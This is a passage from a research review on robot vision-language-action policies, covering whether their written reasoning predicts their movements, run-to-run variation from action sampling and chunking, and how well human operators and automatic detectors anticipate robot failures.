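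Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured the mismatch between reasoning and movement in DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short paragraph of reasoning before each chunk of ten actions. They searched the text for an intention to grasp or release and checked whether the gripper's fingers then moved more than 2 mm. The fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, they moved 2 mm or less.

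The 9.0% figure makes the text look worse than it is. Ten actions take about half a second in this simulator, so a robot still reaching for an object would count as not following its stated intention to grasp it. So would a robot already holding the object, which would not need to close its fingers further. Movements opposite to the stated intention are harder to explain, although a keyword search may also pick up a release planned for later. When the text mentioned releasing, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so an operator who expected it to open within the next half second would usually have been wrong.

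Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning while the robot worked. The share of correct statements about what to do next, as judged by another AI model, rose from 69% to 86%, but task success stayed at about 78%. In a separate test, the robot succeeded in 86 of 100 runs with its own reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

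The written reasoning does affect the same policy in other conditions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong objects reduced its success rate by about 86 percentage points. Supplying the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 of those points. The tests used the LIBERO scene that ten tasks share, where only words can identify the goal. Written reasoning, like instructions, thus seems to have more influence when the image does not already determine the task.

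The evidence from self-driving models is similarly mixed. Karnik and colleagues found that correcting the reasoning of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 reduced collisions in difficult simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. The car also slowed down more in total after statements about braking. But the corrected model made more than twice as many of these statements, so the total doesn't show how often the car slowed down after making one.

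Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used an AI judge to compare driving models' written justifications with their planned paths. In tests on about 20,000 scenes, the two matched between 38% and 71% of the time, depending on the model's training. In one scene with a cyclist, a model generated a justification for slowing down but a planned path in which the car sped up.

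### Predicting the robot and correcting it

Foutter and colleagues point out that even a perfect match between the text and the action would not prove that the text determined the action, since the model could have produced both separately from the same image. This matters when an operator edits the text to correct the robot, because the edit only works if the action depends on the text. An operator who only wants to predict the robot may not need that dependence, as long as the match holds.

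A planned position can also be visible without affecting the robot. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 so that one part wrote waypoints and another moved the arm. Each waypoint gave a target position, a gripper setting and a duration, much like the target values in a cockpit. When they replaced each target position with the arm's current position, success on a set of long tasks stayed at 91.0%, because the acting part could determine the movements from the images and the instruction.

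The original waypoints might still have predicted the arm's movements well, but an operator who changed one would have had little effect. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the connection between the two parts, success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets lowered it by 7.4 percentage points. They built this system for their experiment, so the results do not show how well the standard π0.5 follows its own written subtasks.

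Training a model to match its movements to its written reasoning can make the two agree more often. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), this training raised agreement about the gripper from 69.8% to 91.8%.

The need for speed makes it harder for an operator to know what a robot is trying to do. Before Xie and colleagues sped up their planner, it took more than a second to write each plan on a real robot, and the robot's arms stood still 71% of the time. *Fast ECoT* (2025) saved time by letting a robot act while it was still writing its reasoning, but the robot's actions then generally depended less on that reasoning.

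### Can subtasks serve as modes?

One position is that mode awareness still applies to learned policies, with subtasks as the modes. Degani and colleagues define a mode as a "manner of behavior", so picking up a plate and wiping a table can be different modes even if no engineer has named them. A robot's operator can miss a change of subtask that they did not command, or intervene as if the previous subtask were still active. Sarter and Woods studied these errors in pilots, so their findings about indirect mode changes and weak feedback should also be useful for learned policies.

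On the opposing view, a mode label is useful only when it stands for one of a finite, documented set of behaviors. A pilot can look up what altitude hold does and what ends it, but a planner that generates free-form text can produce a subtask nobody has seen before, and the same words may lead to different movements in another scene. State-machine summaries built from recordings can miss new behavior. On this view, operators should predict what the robot will do from its movements and its past performance in similar situations.

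Documentation allowed analysts to find the flaw in the MD-88's autopilot and test a repair, though it did not protect the captain. Finding and repairing flaws is much harder with a policy that analysts can only sample. Airline crews who relied on observation often noticed problems late, and an operator watching a robot arm may have the same difficulty because the arm may start toward two neighboring objects in the same way.

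The evidence so far supports neither position for all robots. In the shared layout, OpenVLA-OFT followed a new instruction so reliably that the instruction worked much like a mode. New instructions had almost no effect on the same type of policy when it had learned each task in a separate layout. The operator would see the same words in both cases, so they would also need to know how the robot had performed in that kind of scene.

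An experiment could test how much seeing a robot's written subtask helps operators predict its actions. Researchers would pause the robot at random moments and ask operators which object it would touch next and whether it would grasp or release. Some operators would see the subtask as well as the robot, and others would see only the robot. The test should include scenes where several tasks are plausible, since people might guess correctly without the text in a familiar scene. If operators who saw the subtask predicted better, including in new scenes, the result would support treating subtasks as modes. If they did no better, or made confident mistakes when the text and action disagreed, the result would support relying on observation.

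Researchers would also need to change the subtask while keeping the scene fixed, as Xie and colleagues did with waypoints, to find out whether an operator could redirect the robot by changing its subtask. Long recordings could show whether the list of subtasks and transitions stops growing. If it does, and each subtask leads to similar behavior every time, engineers could document the subtasks much as they document cockpit modes. If new subtasks or transitions keep appearing, a manual could not prepare an operator for all of them.

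## Why a learned policy may act differently in the same situation

An operator who knows which subtask a robot is working on may still not know how the robot will carry it out. A robot fetching a cup may pass a box on the left in one run and on the right in the next, even though the instruction and the scene look the same. This may happen because many policies use random numbers to generate their actions, or because a policy can respond strongly to differences in the scene that a person would not notice.

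### Why averaging demonstrations fails

Learned policies often imitate human demonstrations, and people do the same task in different ways. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) note that recordings do not label some influences on the demonstrator, such as strategy or handedness. If half of the demonstrators pass a box on the left and half on the right, the data contain two good actions for the same camera image. A policy that reproduces both has a multi-peaked output.

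The simplest policy gives one action for each image, and its training minimizes the average squared error. Suppose the demonstrated paths run 20 cm to the left or right of the box's center, equally often. A policy that always goes right matches half of the demonstrations and misses the others by 40 cm, so its average squared error is (0² + 40²)/2 = 800. A policy that aims at the center misses every demonstration by 20 cm, so its average squared error is 400. The training therefore favors driving into the box. If 80% of the demonstrators went left, the path with the lowest error would be 12 cm left of center, which still hits any box more than 24 cm wide.

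*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated navigation task with four open passages. A policy that always chose the same action in a given situation sometimes reached the goal but often got stuck near an obstacle. A policy that drew its actions at random from a learned distribution used all four passages, taking them 20, 24, 29 and 24 times in 100 runs.

### How a policy draws an action chunk

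*Diffusion Policy* (2023) was an early system that generated robot actions by refining random noise. Many newer policies, including π0.5, use a related method called flow matching. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe how it produces a chunk:

1. The policy receives an observation o, such as the latest camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
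2. The software fills an entire chunk, A, with random numbers. In their robot experiments, a chunk had 50 actions and covered one second.
3. The network computes a velocity, v, which gives the direction and rate at which each number should change.
4. The software changes the numbers by a fraction of that velocity, A ← A + v(A, o, τ)/n, and repeats this n times as τ goes from 0 to 1. The robot experiments used five steps.
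5. The robot carries out some of the resulting actions, and the process starts again with a new observation and new random numbers.

The table shows how the random start determines whether the robot goes left or right, using a chunk with a single number, the robot's sideways position. It assumes equal peaks at 20 cm left (−20) and 20 cm right (+20), starting noise with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and a perfectly trained network.

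| Random start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 cm | +8.0 | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.9 | +20.0 |
| −10 cm | −8.0 | −6.6 | −6.8 | −11.9 | −20.0 |

In the first steps, the number is mostly noise and fits either side almost equally well, so the network moves it toward the middle. As τ rises, the number fits one side better, and the network moves it to that side's peak. If 80% of the demonstrations went left, about 80% of the random starts would end on the left.

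Diffusion policies also turn noise into actions over several steps, and some add fresh noise along the way.

A display cannot directly read the probability of each behavior from such a policy. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) explains that diffusion and flow policies have no convenient formula for the probability of an action. Software could instead sample many action chunks for the same observation and count how many follow each behavior. With 32 chunks and a true probability of 80%, the estimate would typically be off by about seven percentage points.

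### Ten left passes and then a right

Suppose a robot's policy goes left with probability 0.8 and chooses independently on each run. The robot will go left ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An operator who sees this could easily conclude that the robot always goes left and stand on the right, even though the robot still has a one in five chance of going right on the next run.

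Ten runs are too few to rule out even a common alternative behavior. A robot that passes on the right 26% of the time would still pass on the left every time in about 5% of sets of ten runs. When it does pass on the right, the operator has an automation surprise but hasn't missed a mode change, because the policy, the instruction and any displayed subtask haven't changed.

The robot can also change sides within a run, because each chunk starts from new random numbers. If each of four chunks is independently equally likely to go to either side, all four go to the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. In the other 87.5% of runs, the chunks go to different sides, and the robot may hesitate or reverse. If each chunk instead has an 80% chance of going to one particular side, all four go to the same side in 41% of runs.

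In practice, each chunk depends partly on earlier ones. Once the robot is well to the left of the box, its camera images resemble demonstrations that went left, so the next chunk will probably continue that way. The robot is most likely to switch routes while it is still in front of the box and both routes are open.

*SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how abruptly π0.5 moved in ten long simulated tasks, each run 130 times. The score for abrupt changes averaged 0.195 where one chunk met the next and 0.094 within chunks. Some of these jumps reverse the robot's direction, while others continue the same way from a slightly different position. The score therefore does not show how often the robot switched strategies.

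### Committing to a chunk or averaging several

A robot can avoid switching by carrying out more of each chunk before it starts a new one, but this makes it slower to react. If it executes 25 actions at 50 per second and a cup moves just after the camera takes an image, the robot may not react for half a second or more. *When to Switch* (2026) notes that the later actions in a long chunk become unreliable without new observations.

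Liu and colleagues measured this tradeoff by adding random disturbances to the movements of a simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block. The table gives the robot's success rates.

| Disturbance | Commit to each chunk | Draw a new chunk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| Moderate (1.0) | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Strong (1.5) | 13.0% | 29.5% |

Committing worked better only when the robot's movements went as planned. A designer therefore cannot choose one chunk length that is best everywhere.

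Another remedy comes from ACT, a 2023 system by Zhao and colleagues. The robot computes overlapping action chunks and averages their predictions for the same moment. This smooths out small disagreements, but if one chunk goes left around the box and another goes right, the average goes into the box. Averaging also makes the robot respond less to the latest image, because it includes predictions made from older ones.

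In Zhan and colleagues' tests, averaging produced the smoothest motion but reduced the success rate from 94.8% to 82.7%. It did even worse when Black and colleagues tested it on real robot arms with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. The arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered a protective stop. Liu and colleagues, however, found that averaging was competitive on several of their seven simulated tasks and reduced performance on two.

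### Choosing or generating a consistent chunk

Bidirectional Decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, draws several chunks at every step and keeps the best one. It scores each candidate in two ways:

- *Backward coherence* measures the distance from the previously selected chunk where the two overlap, with less weight on actions further in the future.
- *Forward contrast* favors candidates that are close to other samples from a well-trained policy and far from those of a poorly trained version.

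The method needs enough candidates. If the robot has started to the right and only 20% of new chunks continue that way, a single draw will probably reverse its direction. With 16 draws, there is a 97% chance that at least one will continue to the right.

Across the seven simulated tasks, the method improved performance by 32% compared with drawing one new chunk at each step. Under moderate disturbance, it raised the success rate on the block-pushing task from 38.3% to 45.3%. In a real-world test with a moving cup, its success rate was about twice that of the alternatives, though each method had only 20 trials.

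Computing and comparing 16 candidate chunks took 25.9 milliseconds, compared with 13.2 for a single chunk. Backward coherence can also keep the robot on an outdated plan, for example after an object has moved. Forward contrast is meant to correct this.

Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced, keeps each new chunk consistent with the current one as the policy generates it. The software starts computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. If the computation takes 120 milliseconds and the robot performs an action every 20 milliseconds, it will perform six more actions before the new chunk is ready. The software keeps those six fixed and generates the rest to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. It also pulls the actions that follow toward the old plan, less strongly the later they come, and leaves the last part of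 the chunk unconstrained.

Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with averaging and with pausing between chunks, in 480 runs of six real tasks such as lighting a candle and folding shirts. Robots using real-time chunking completed the most work per unit of time at every delay, although their lead was statistically significant only with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. The added delay did not slow them down, while robots that paused between chunks became steadily slower.

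Robots using this method still cannot respond during the frozen actions. At the longest delay, about 16 actions were frozen, or a third of a second of movement. If someone reaches in front of the robot during that time, it will continue its planned movement unless a separate safety system intervenes. The extra calculation also increased the policy's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Zhan and colleagues' method, SEAM, nudges each new chunk toward the unused part of the previous one, using a calculation that takes less compute. The table compares it with the other methods on the same ten tasks. Lower abruptness means smoother motion where chunks meet, and the last column covers only the steps that turn noise into actions.

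| Method | Success | Abruptness | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 94.8% | 0.195 | 282 ms |
| Averaging | 82.7% | 0.031 | 282 ms, repeated at every step |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 345 ms |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 286 ms |

### Newer methods for long delays

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares real-time chunking with three newer methods. One trains the policy with simulated delays so that it learns to continue from actions already underway. VLASH estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk begins. A2C2 keeps the chunk but adds a small network that corrects each action using the latest observation. The table shows approximate success rates on simulated tabletop tasks. A delay of 20 steps would be 0.4 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

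| Method | No delay | 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 lets the robot adjust in the middle of a chunk, which reduces the usual conflict between consistency and responsiveness, but it increased the computation per chunk by 75%. Simulating delays during training added almost no computing time during use, but the policy needed extra training. VLASH's results are probably too optimistic because the test supplied the robot's true future position, which a real robot would have to estimate.

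Real-time chunking did much worse in Agouzoul's test than on Black and colleagues' robots. Agouzoul used a different policy and had the robot carry out all 50 actions in each chunk, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

*React When You Need To* (2026) proposes that robots compute a new chunk of actions in response to changes in the environment, rather than on a fixed schedule.

Keeping chunks consistent can stop a robot from changing sides halfway, but the next run may still take the other side, as may the first new chunk after an operator intervenes. Jia and colleagues' policy limits this variation to moments when the demonstrations really differ. A small network estimates a weight w for each part of the action, and the policy starts from this mix:

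start = (1 − w) × recent movement + w × random numbers

The weight w is high at a junction and low in a narrow gap with only one way through. On real robots, the policy needed about 5 milliseconds to compute its actions, compared with 28 for ordinary flow matching. Displaying w might warn an operator that the robot is about to choose between routes, but Jia and colleagues did not test this.

### Variation without random numbers

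Engineers can remove the randomness by using the same starting numbers for every chunk. This may lower the policy's success rate very little. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) set all the starting numbers to zero on three simulated tasks. Compared with random numbers, the success rate was the same on two tasks and fell from 80% to 78% on the third, hanging up a tool.

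Pan and colleagues also questioned whether these policies had learned separate peaks. When they averaged 64 chunks drawn for the same observation, success fell by only two to four percentage points. If the chunks had gone to opposite sides of an obstacle, averaging them should have reduced success much more. Even in situations chosen for their ambiguity, such as a block with equally good routes on both sides, the sampled actions did not form distinct groups.

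These results do not contradict Jia and colleagues' experiment with four passages, which deliberately included several equally good routes. Pan and colleagues suggest that ordinary robot datasets rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same scene, because they have too few demonstrations for such detailed observations. The poor results from averaging in Zhan and colleagues' tests are also weaker evidence of separate peaks than they seem, because the method combined chunks from different moments and some failures may have come from outdated predictions.

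A policy with a single peak can still vary from run to run, because a small change in the scene can move the peak. Suppose a policy without randomness goes left if the box is slightly right of center and right if the box is slightly left of center. If someone puts the box back by hand before each run, an error of a few millimeters determines which way the robot goes. The robot's choice looks random to an operator who cannot see the difference.

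Pan and colleagues tested policies in a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators had done several chores in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, policies with no random sampling varied the order about as much as policies that sampled. The researchers concluded that the policies had learned to switch quickly between behaviors as the observation changed.

In a simulator, an engineer can separate the two causes. Changing the random numbers while keeping the observation fixed shows the effect of sampling. Changing the scene while keeping the random numbers fixed shows how sensitive the policy is to what it observes. A display that showed 32 action chunks sampled for the current image would reveal only the effect of sampling. All 32 might go left, even if they would all go right from a slightly different camera angle.

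### How much scene changes affect robots

Fei and colleagues, who also gave robots empty instructions, included 10,030 variations in camera angle, lighting, layout and other features in their LIBERO-Plus tests. On object-fetching tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time with a different background but only 38.9% with a different camera view. Changing the robot's starting position reduced success to 25.4%.

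*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the task the same and changes only the robot's setup. Nine models succeeded in 93–98% of the standard runs. For the eight tested on all the tasks, average success fell to 76.7% with medium changes and 50.9% with the largest ones. Moving the camera reduced success the most.

*CoRe-VLA* (2026) provides especially clear evidence that the camera view itself affects a policy's success. With an external camera up to 0.9 meters from its usual position, π0.5's success rate fell as low as 13.8%. When software reconstructed the original view, the success rate at that distance rose to 71.5%, with the same starting positions and random seeds.

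Moving a camera 0.9 meters is a large enough change that an operator would notice it. These tests also measure only whether the robot succeeds, so a robot that passed a box on the other side and still fetched the cup would count as unaffected, even if it startled someone standing there.

Some newer systems are much less sensitive. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered π0.5's success rate by 16 percentage points, but a policy designed to handle different cameras lost less than one point. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reached 95.8% success on a sample of LIBERO-Plus variations by letting the robot consult video demonstrations. But the problem remains. *Leap-VLA* (November 2026) reports success falling from 80.4% on the easiest variations to 53.3% on the hardest.

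### How people react to varying behavior

No study seems to have measured how people react when a learned policy samples different actions in the same situation. The closest evidence comes from robots whose behavior varied for other reasons.

In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), people touched a robot arm that pulled away, either always in the same way or in a way that depended on where they touched it. Participants found the uniform reaction easy to learn and said this made it feel safer, though some called it repetitive. Some thought the varying reaction was more lifelike, while others took it as a sign of uncertainty. People could in principle learn the rule behind that variation, but they cannot learn to predict a random draw.

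In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of people encountering a four-legged robot, one participant noticed that the robot sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking, and said that "such inconsistency may scare some people". *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review of research on shared workspaces, reports that unpredictable robots can reduce trust or increase anxiety.

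These studies mostly concern how people feel about a robot. A nervous operator might watch it more closely and take over sooner, or might intervene when the robot has taken another good route. An experiment could compare the same policy with random and fixed seeds, and record when operators intervene and whether they needed to.

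## How well people predict when AI systems and robots will fail

An operator who cannot tell when a robot is about to fail will sometimes step in too late, after it has dropped a cup or become wedged against a wall. The operator will also interrupt some runs that would have succeeded, doing work the robot could have done and perhaps doing it worse.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an alarm on a run that fails, a miss is a failure without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. An operator's decision to step in can also count as an alarm.

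The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, but it is misleading when failures are rare. If a robot fails on 5% of 1,000 runs, a person who always predicts success will be 95% accurate but miss all 50 failures.

| Predictor | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 50% |
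| Catches 90% of failures, with false alarms on 10% of successes | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90% | 90% |

The first predictor is more accurate but catches no failures. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of failures and the percentage of successes that are predicted correctly, so anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%. Only 45 of the second predictor's 140 alarms are real, and an operator who gets about two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all.

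Accuracy can also be misleading when researchers try to predict what operators will do. *MILE* (2025) compared a model that predicts when people will take over from a robot with a rule that always predicts no takeover. People intervened about 30–40% of the time, so the rule was right about 60–70% of the time while missing every takeover.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the runs they give an 80% chance of success do succeed. Checking this takes many runs. In the materials for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a robot estimates that it can pour corn into a pan 80% of the time, and it has succeeded in three out of five runs of a similar task. Those five runs don't show that the robot is overconfident, because a robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of all sets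 of five runs.

Calibration is also not enough by itself, since someone who gives every run in the table a 95% chance of success is perfectly calibrated and still catches no failures. It matters because the operator has to weigh the risk of failure against the cost of acting. Stepping in is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that the robot will fail without help, r is the chance that help prevents the failure, L is the cost of a failure and C is the cost of stepping in. If a failure wastes ten minutes, stepping in takes one minute and help works half the time, the operator should act once p exceeds 20%. Someone who mistakes a 20% risk for a 5% risk will wait too long.

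### What people infer from an AI's past answers

Much of the research on predicting AI failures concerns software that gives advice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a user's mental model as a function that labels each input by whether the user trusts the AI on it. A perfect model would match the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Users learn this boundary through experience, and the paper reports that these mental models can greatly improve the joint performance of person and AI.

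An update can change which cases an AI system gets wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to handle the other 20 alone. A new version is right on 90 but fails on eight of the original 80. A user who still trusts it on all 80 will accept eight wrong answers, where they previously accepted none. Bansal and colleagues therefore argued that updates should stay compatible with what users expect. Retraining a robot's policy could cause the same problem for its operator.

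Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Participants estimated how likely the model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A statistical model fitted to the data predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

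People's generalizations often failed. For example, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues also concluded that more capable models can do worse in high-stakes uses because they inspire false confidence. The evidence for this is weak. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest of eight models, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs.

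A likely reason for these failures is that people assume that what is hard for a person is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found this in 2024, according to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). Human judgments of difficulty can still help predict how accurate an AI will be. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately on questions that human experts had rated as easier or more feasible to predict. These ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence. Seeing errors also makes people more cautious in general. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirmed that people who saw more errors used the AI less.

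### When people step in to help a robot

Someone watching a robot has more information than a list of past answers provides, because they can see the run unfold. In the January 2026 study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators. The study measured both when participants intervened and how much their interventions helped. Its 27 participants (11 novices, 11 intermediates and five experienced operators) watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded movements, which led to a failure the researchers had designed. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the simulator then calculated how much more the robot would have explored.

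The robot covered significantly more ground after help from intermediate or experienced operators than alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

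Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at only 4.2, although eight of the 27 participants gave no rating.

The study is small, and its statistical test appears to have treated each person's four interventions as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Every run also contained a failure, so the study cannot give a false alarm rate or show whether a novice who stepped in early foresaw the problem or steps in early on every run.

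The effect of practice is also uncertain, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not follow anyone as they learned. The experienced operators had used the simulator for one to five years, so they knew which difficulties the robot could escape without help. Some novices did change their approach between tunnels and began intervening to improve efficiency.

Most participants relied on visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was near a wall. One waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Supervisors in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also watched for a robot that stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded about 2,000 runs of three simulated tasks by eight people familiar with remote control. For every participant and task,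 the robot made less progress just before a takeover than at other times.

These people mostly noticed failures that had already begun. That may be soon enough for a robot stuck in a tunnel, but it is too late for one about to knock over a glass. Every participant in *Q-OIL* also took a less efficient path when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the beginning.

People can also take a long time to react to a failure. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors in everyday settings, the average reaction time was 18.8 seconds. A few very slow reactions probably raised this average, since the standard deviation was 36.6 seconds. The people in the study may have been paying attention to something else, so an operator whose job is to watch for failures might react sooner.

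The robot can also alert a person when it needs help. Most of the 27 participants in the tunnel study preferred this, especially the novices. The system in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* learned to send alerts when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be able to help. These two likelihoods correspond to p and r in the formula above. In a test with a physical robot, the system reduced the number of alerts and the supervisors' workload, and improved task performance.

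### Automatic failure detectors

A failure detector scores each moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute this score from the policy's internal activity, using successful and failed runs of several tasks, and then tests it on tasks it has not seen. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful demonstrations. Its score measures how unusual the robot's observations or actions are compared with those demonstrations.

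Both set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Run the policy and keep a set of successful runs.
2. Record how the score changes during each one.
3. Choose a threshold for each moment so that a chosen share of successful runs, such as 95%, stay below it from start to finish.
4. Raise an alarm when a new run goes above it.

With these settings, no more than about 5% of successful runs should cause a false alarm. That guarantee assumes new runs resemble the earlier ones. When Xu and colleagues gave a real robot a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar color, most versions of the detector produced many more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

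The table below shows how well the detectors separated failures from successes. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, on unseen tasks | ROC-AUC | 78% | 64% at most |
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | About 76% | About 74% |
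| Best of the other methods tested alongside *SAFE*, on unseen tasks | ROC-AUC | 74% | Lower than SAFE |

The two measures are not interchangeable, and the figures for FAIL-Detect are somewhat inflated because they average the best result among several ways of computing the score. Still, performance on physical robots is well below the level at which an operator could stop watching them.

Designers of failure detectors can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its possible actions also vary widely. This rule still caught 91% of failures. Requiring only one of the two signs makes the detector faster and more sensitive, which may be better when the robot is near people, but it causes more false alarms.

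### Is the detector predicting or waiting?

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a failure detector can score well without information about what the robot is doing. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time runs out, so an alarm that goes off when a run lasts unusually long will catch most failures.

The researchers built such a clock and compared it with FIPER on five tasks. The clock's balanced accuracy was about as good as FIPER's or better on four of them. The gap was largest when the robot had to push a T-shaped block, where the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. Both caught nearly all the failures in that task, but FIPER raised false alarms on 56% of the successful runs and the clock on 6%.

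But the clock's alarms come late. On a score that rewards early alarms, it was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. When Li and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time, which the clock cannot distinguish at that point, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks where they could calculate it. They concluded that nobody has yet established that these detectors give useful early warning.

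*SAFE* reduced this problem in its main simulated tests by comparing all runs of a task at the same length, so the objection applies less to its results. The objection does apply to people, because the participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a stuck robot also relied on elapsed time. A good comparison between people and detectors would therefore stop every video at the same moment and have both predict whether the run will fail.

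### People compared with detectors

No study seems to have measured people's hits and false alarms on the runs used to test *SAFE* or FAIL-Detect. *SAFE* marks when a person would say that a run had failed or needed help, and finds that its detector could sometimes raise an alarm earlier. But it marks only failed runs, so the person had no opportunity to raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues found that FAIL-Detect's alarms often came at moments that make sense to people, such as when a part slipped from the gripper, but they supported this only with examples.

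In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) describe a system that watched ten-second videos from a robot's camera and judged whether the robot would get a good view of a gauge. According to their summary, the most reliable version made its judgment one to three seconds before a human observer could tell.

That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured it at a stricter threshold than the one that gave this version its reported accuracy of about 91%. At the stricter threshold, the system correctly classified only 76% of successes and 89% of known failures. The researchers do not report how often the human observer was wrong. In the demonstration on a real robot, the system took about three minutes to reach each verdict, mostly because of network delays. A person was controlling that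 robot remotely, so the system was not predicting the failures of a learned policy.

It is unknown whether people and detectors miss the same failures, but this strongly affects how much a detector helps an operator. For example, an operator might miss 20% of failures and a detector 25%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 5% of failures. If the detector misses every failure that the operator misses, it adds no protection.

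Different detectors often make different mistakes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that works well when the robot moves jerkily with one that works well when it keeps retrying the same action. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 vision-language models as judges of 2,197 finished attempts. On average, both models in a pair were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. But a majority vote of the best three models had a balanced accuracy of only 78%, compared with 76% for the best single model in the same test.

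The judges did especially badly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, and an analysis of one strong model's reasoning found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. People watching the same video might also struggle to tell, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not test this. An operator beside the robot, unlike a remote one, could lean in or touch the part.

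### Do smooth motion and fluent speech mislead people?

A robot controlled by a learned policy can miss an object and keep moving as if it were holding it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper toward the plate. *SAFE* reports that two other policies missed a grasp and went on to the placing movement. A person who notices that they have missed a bowl stops and tries again. Smooth movement toward the table is therefore good evidence that a person is holding the bowl, but the same inference can be wrong for a robot.

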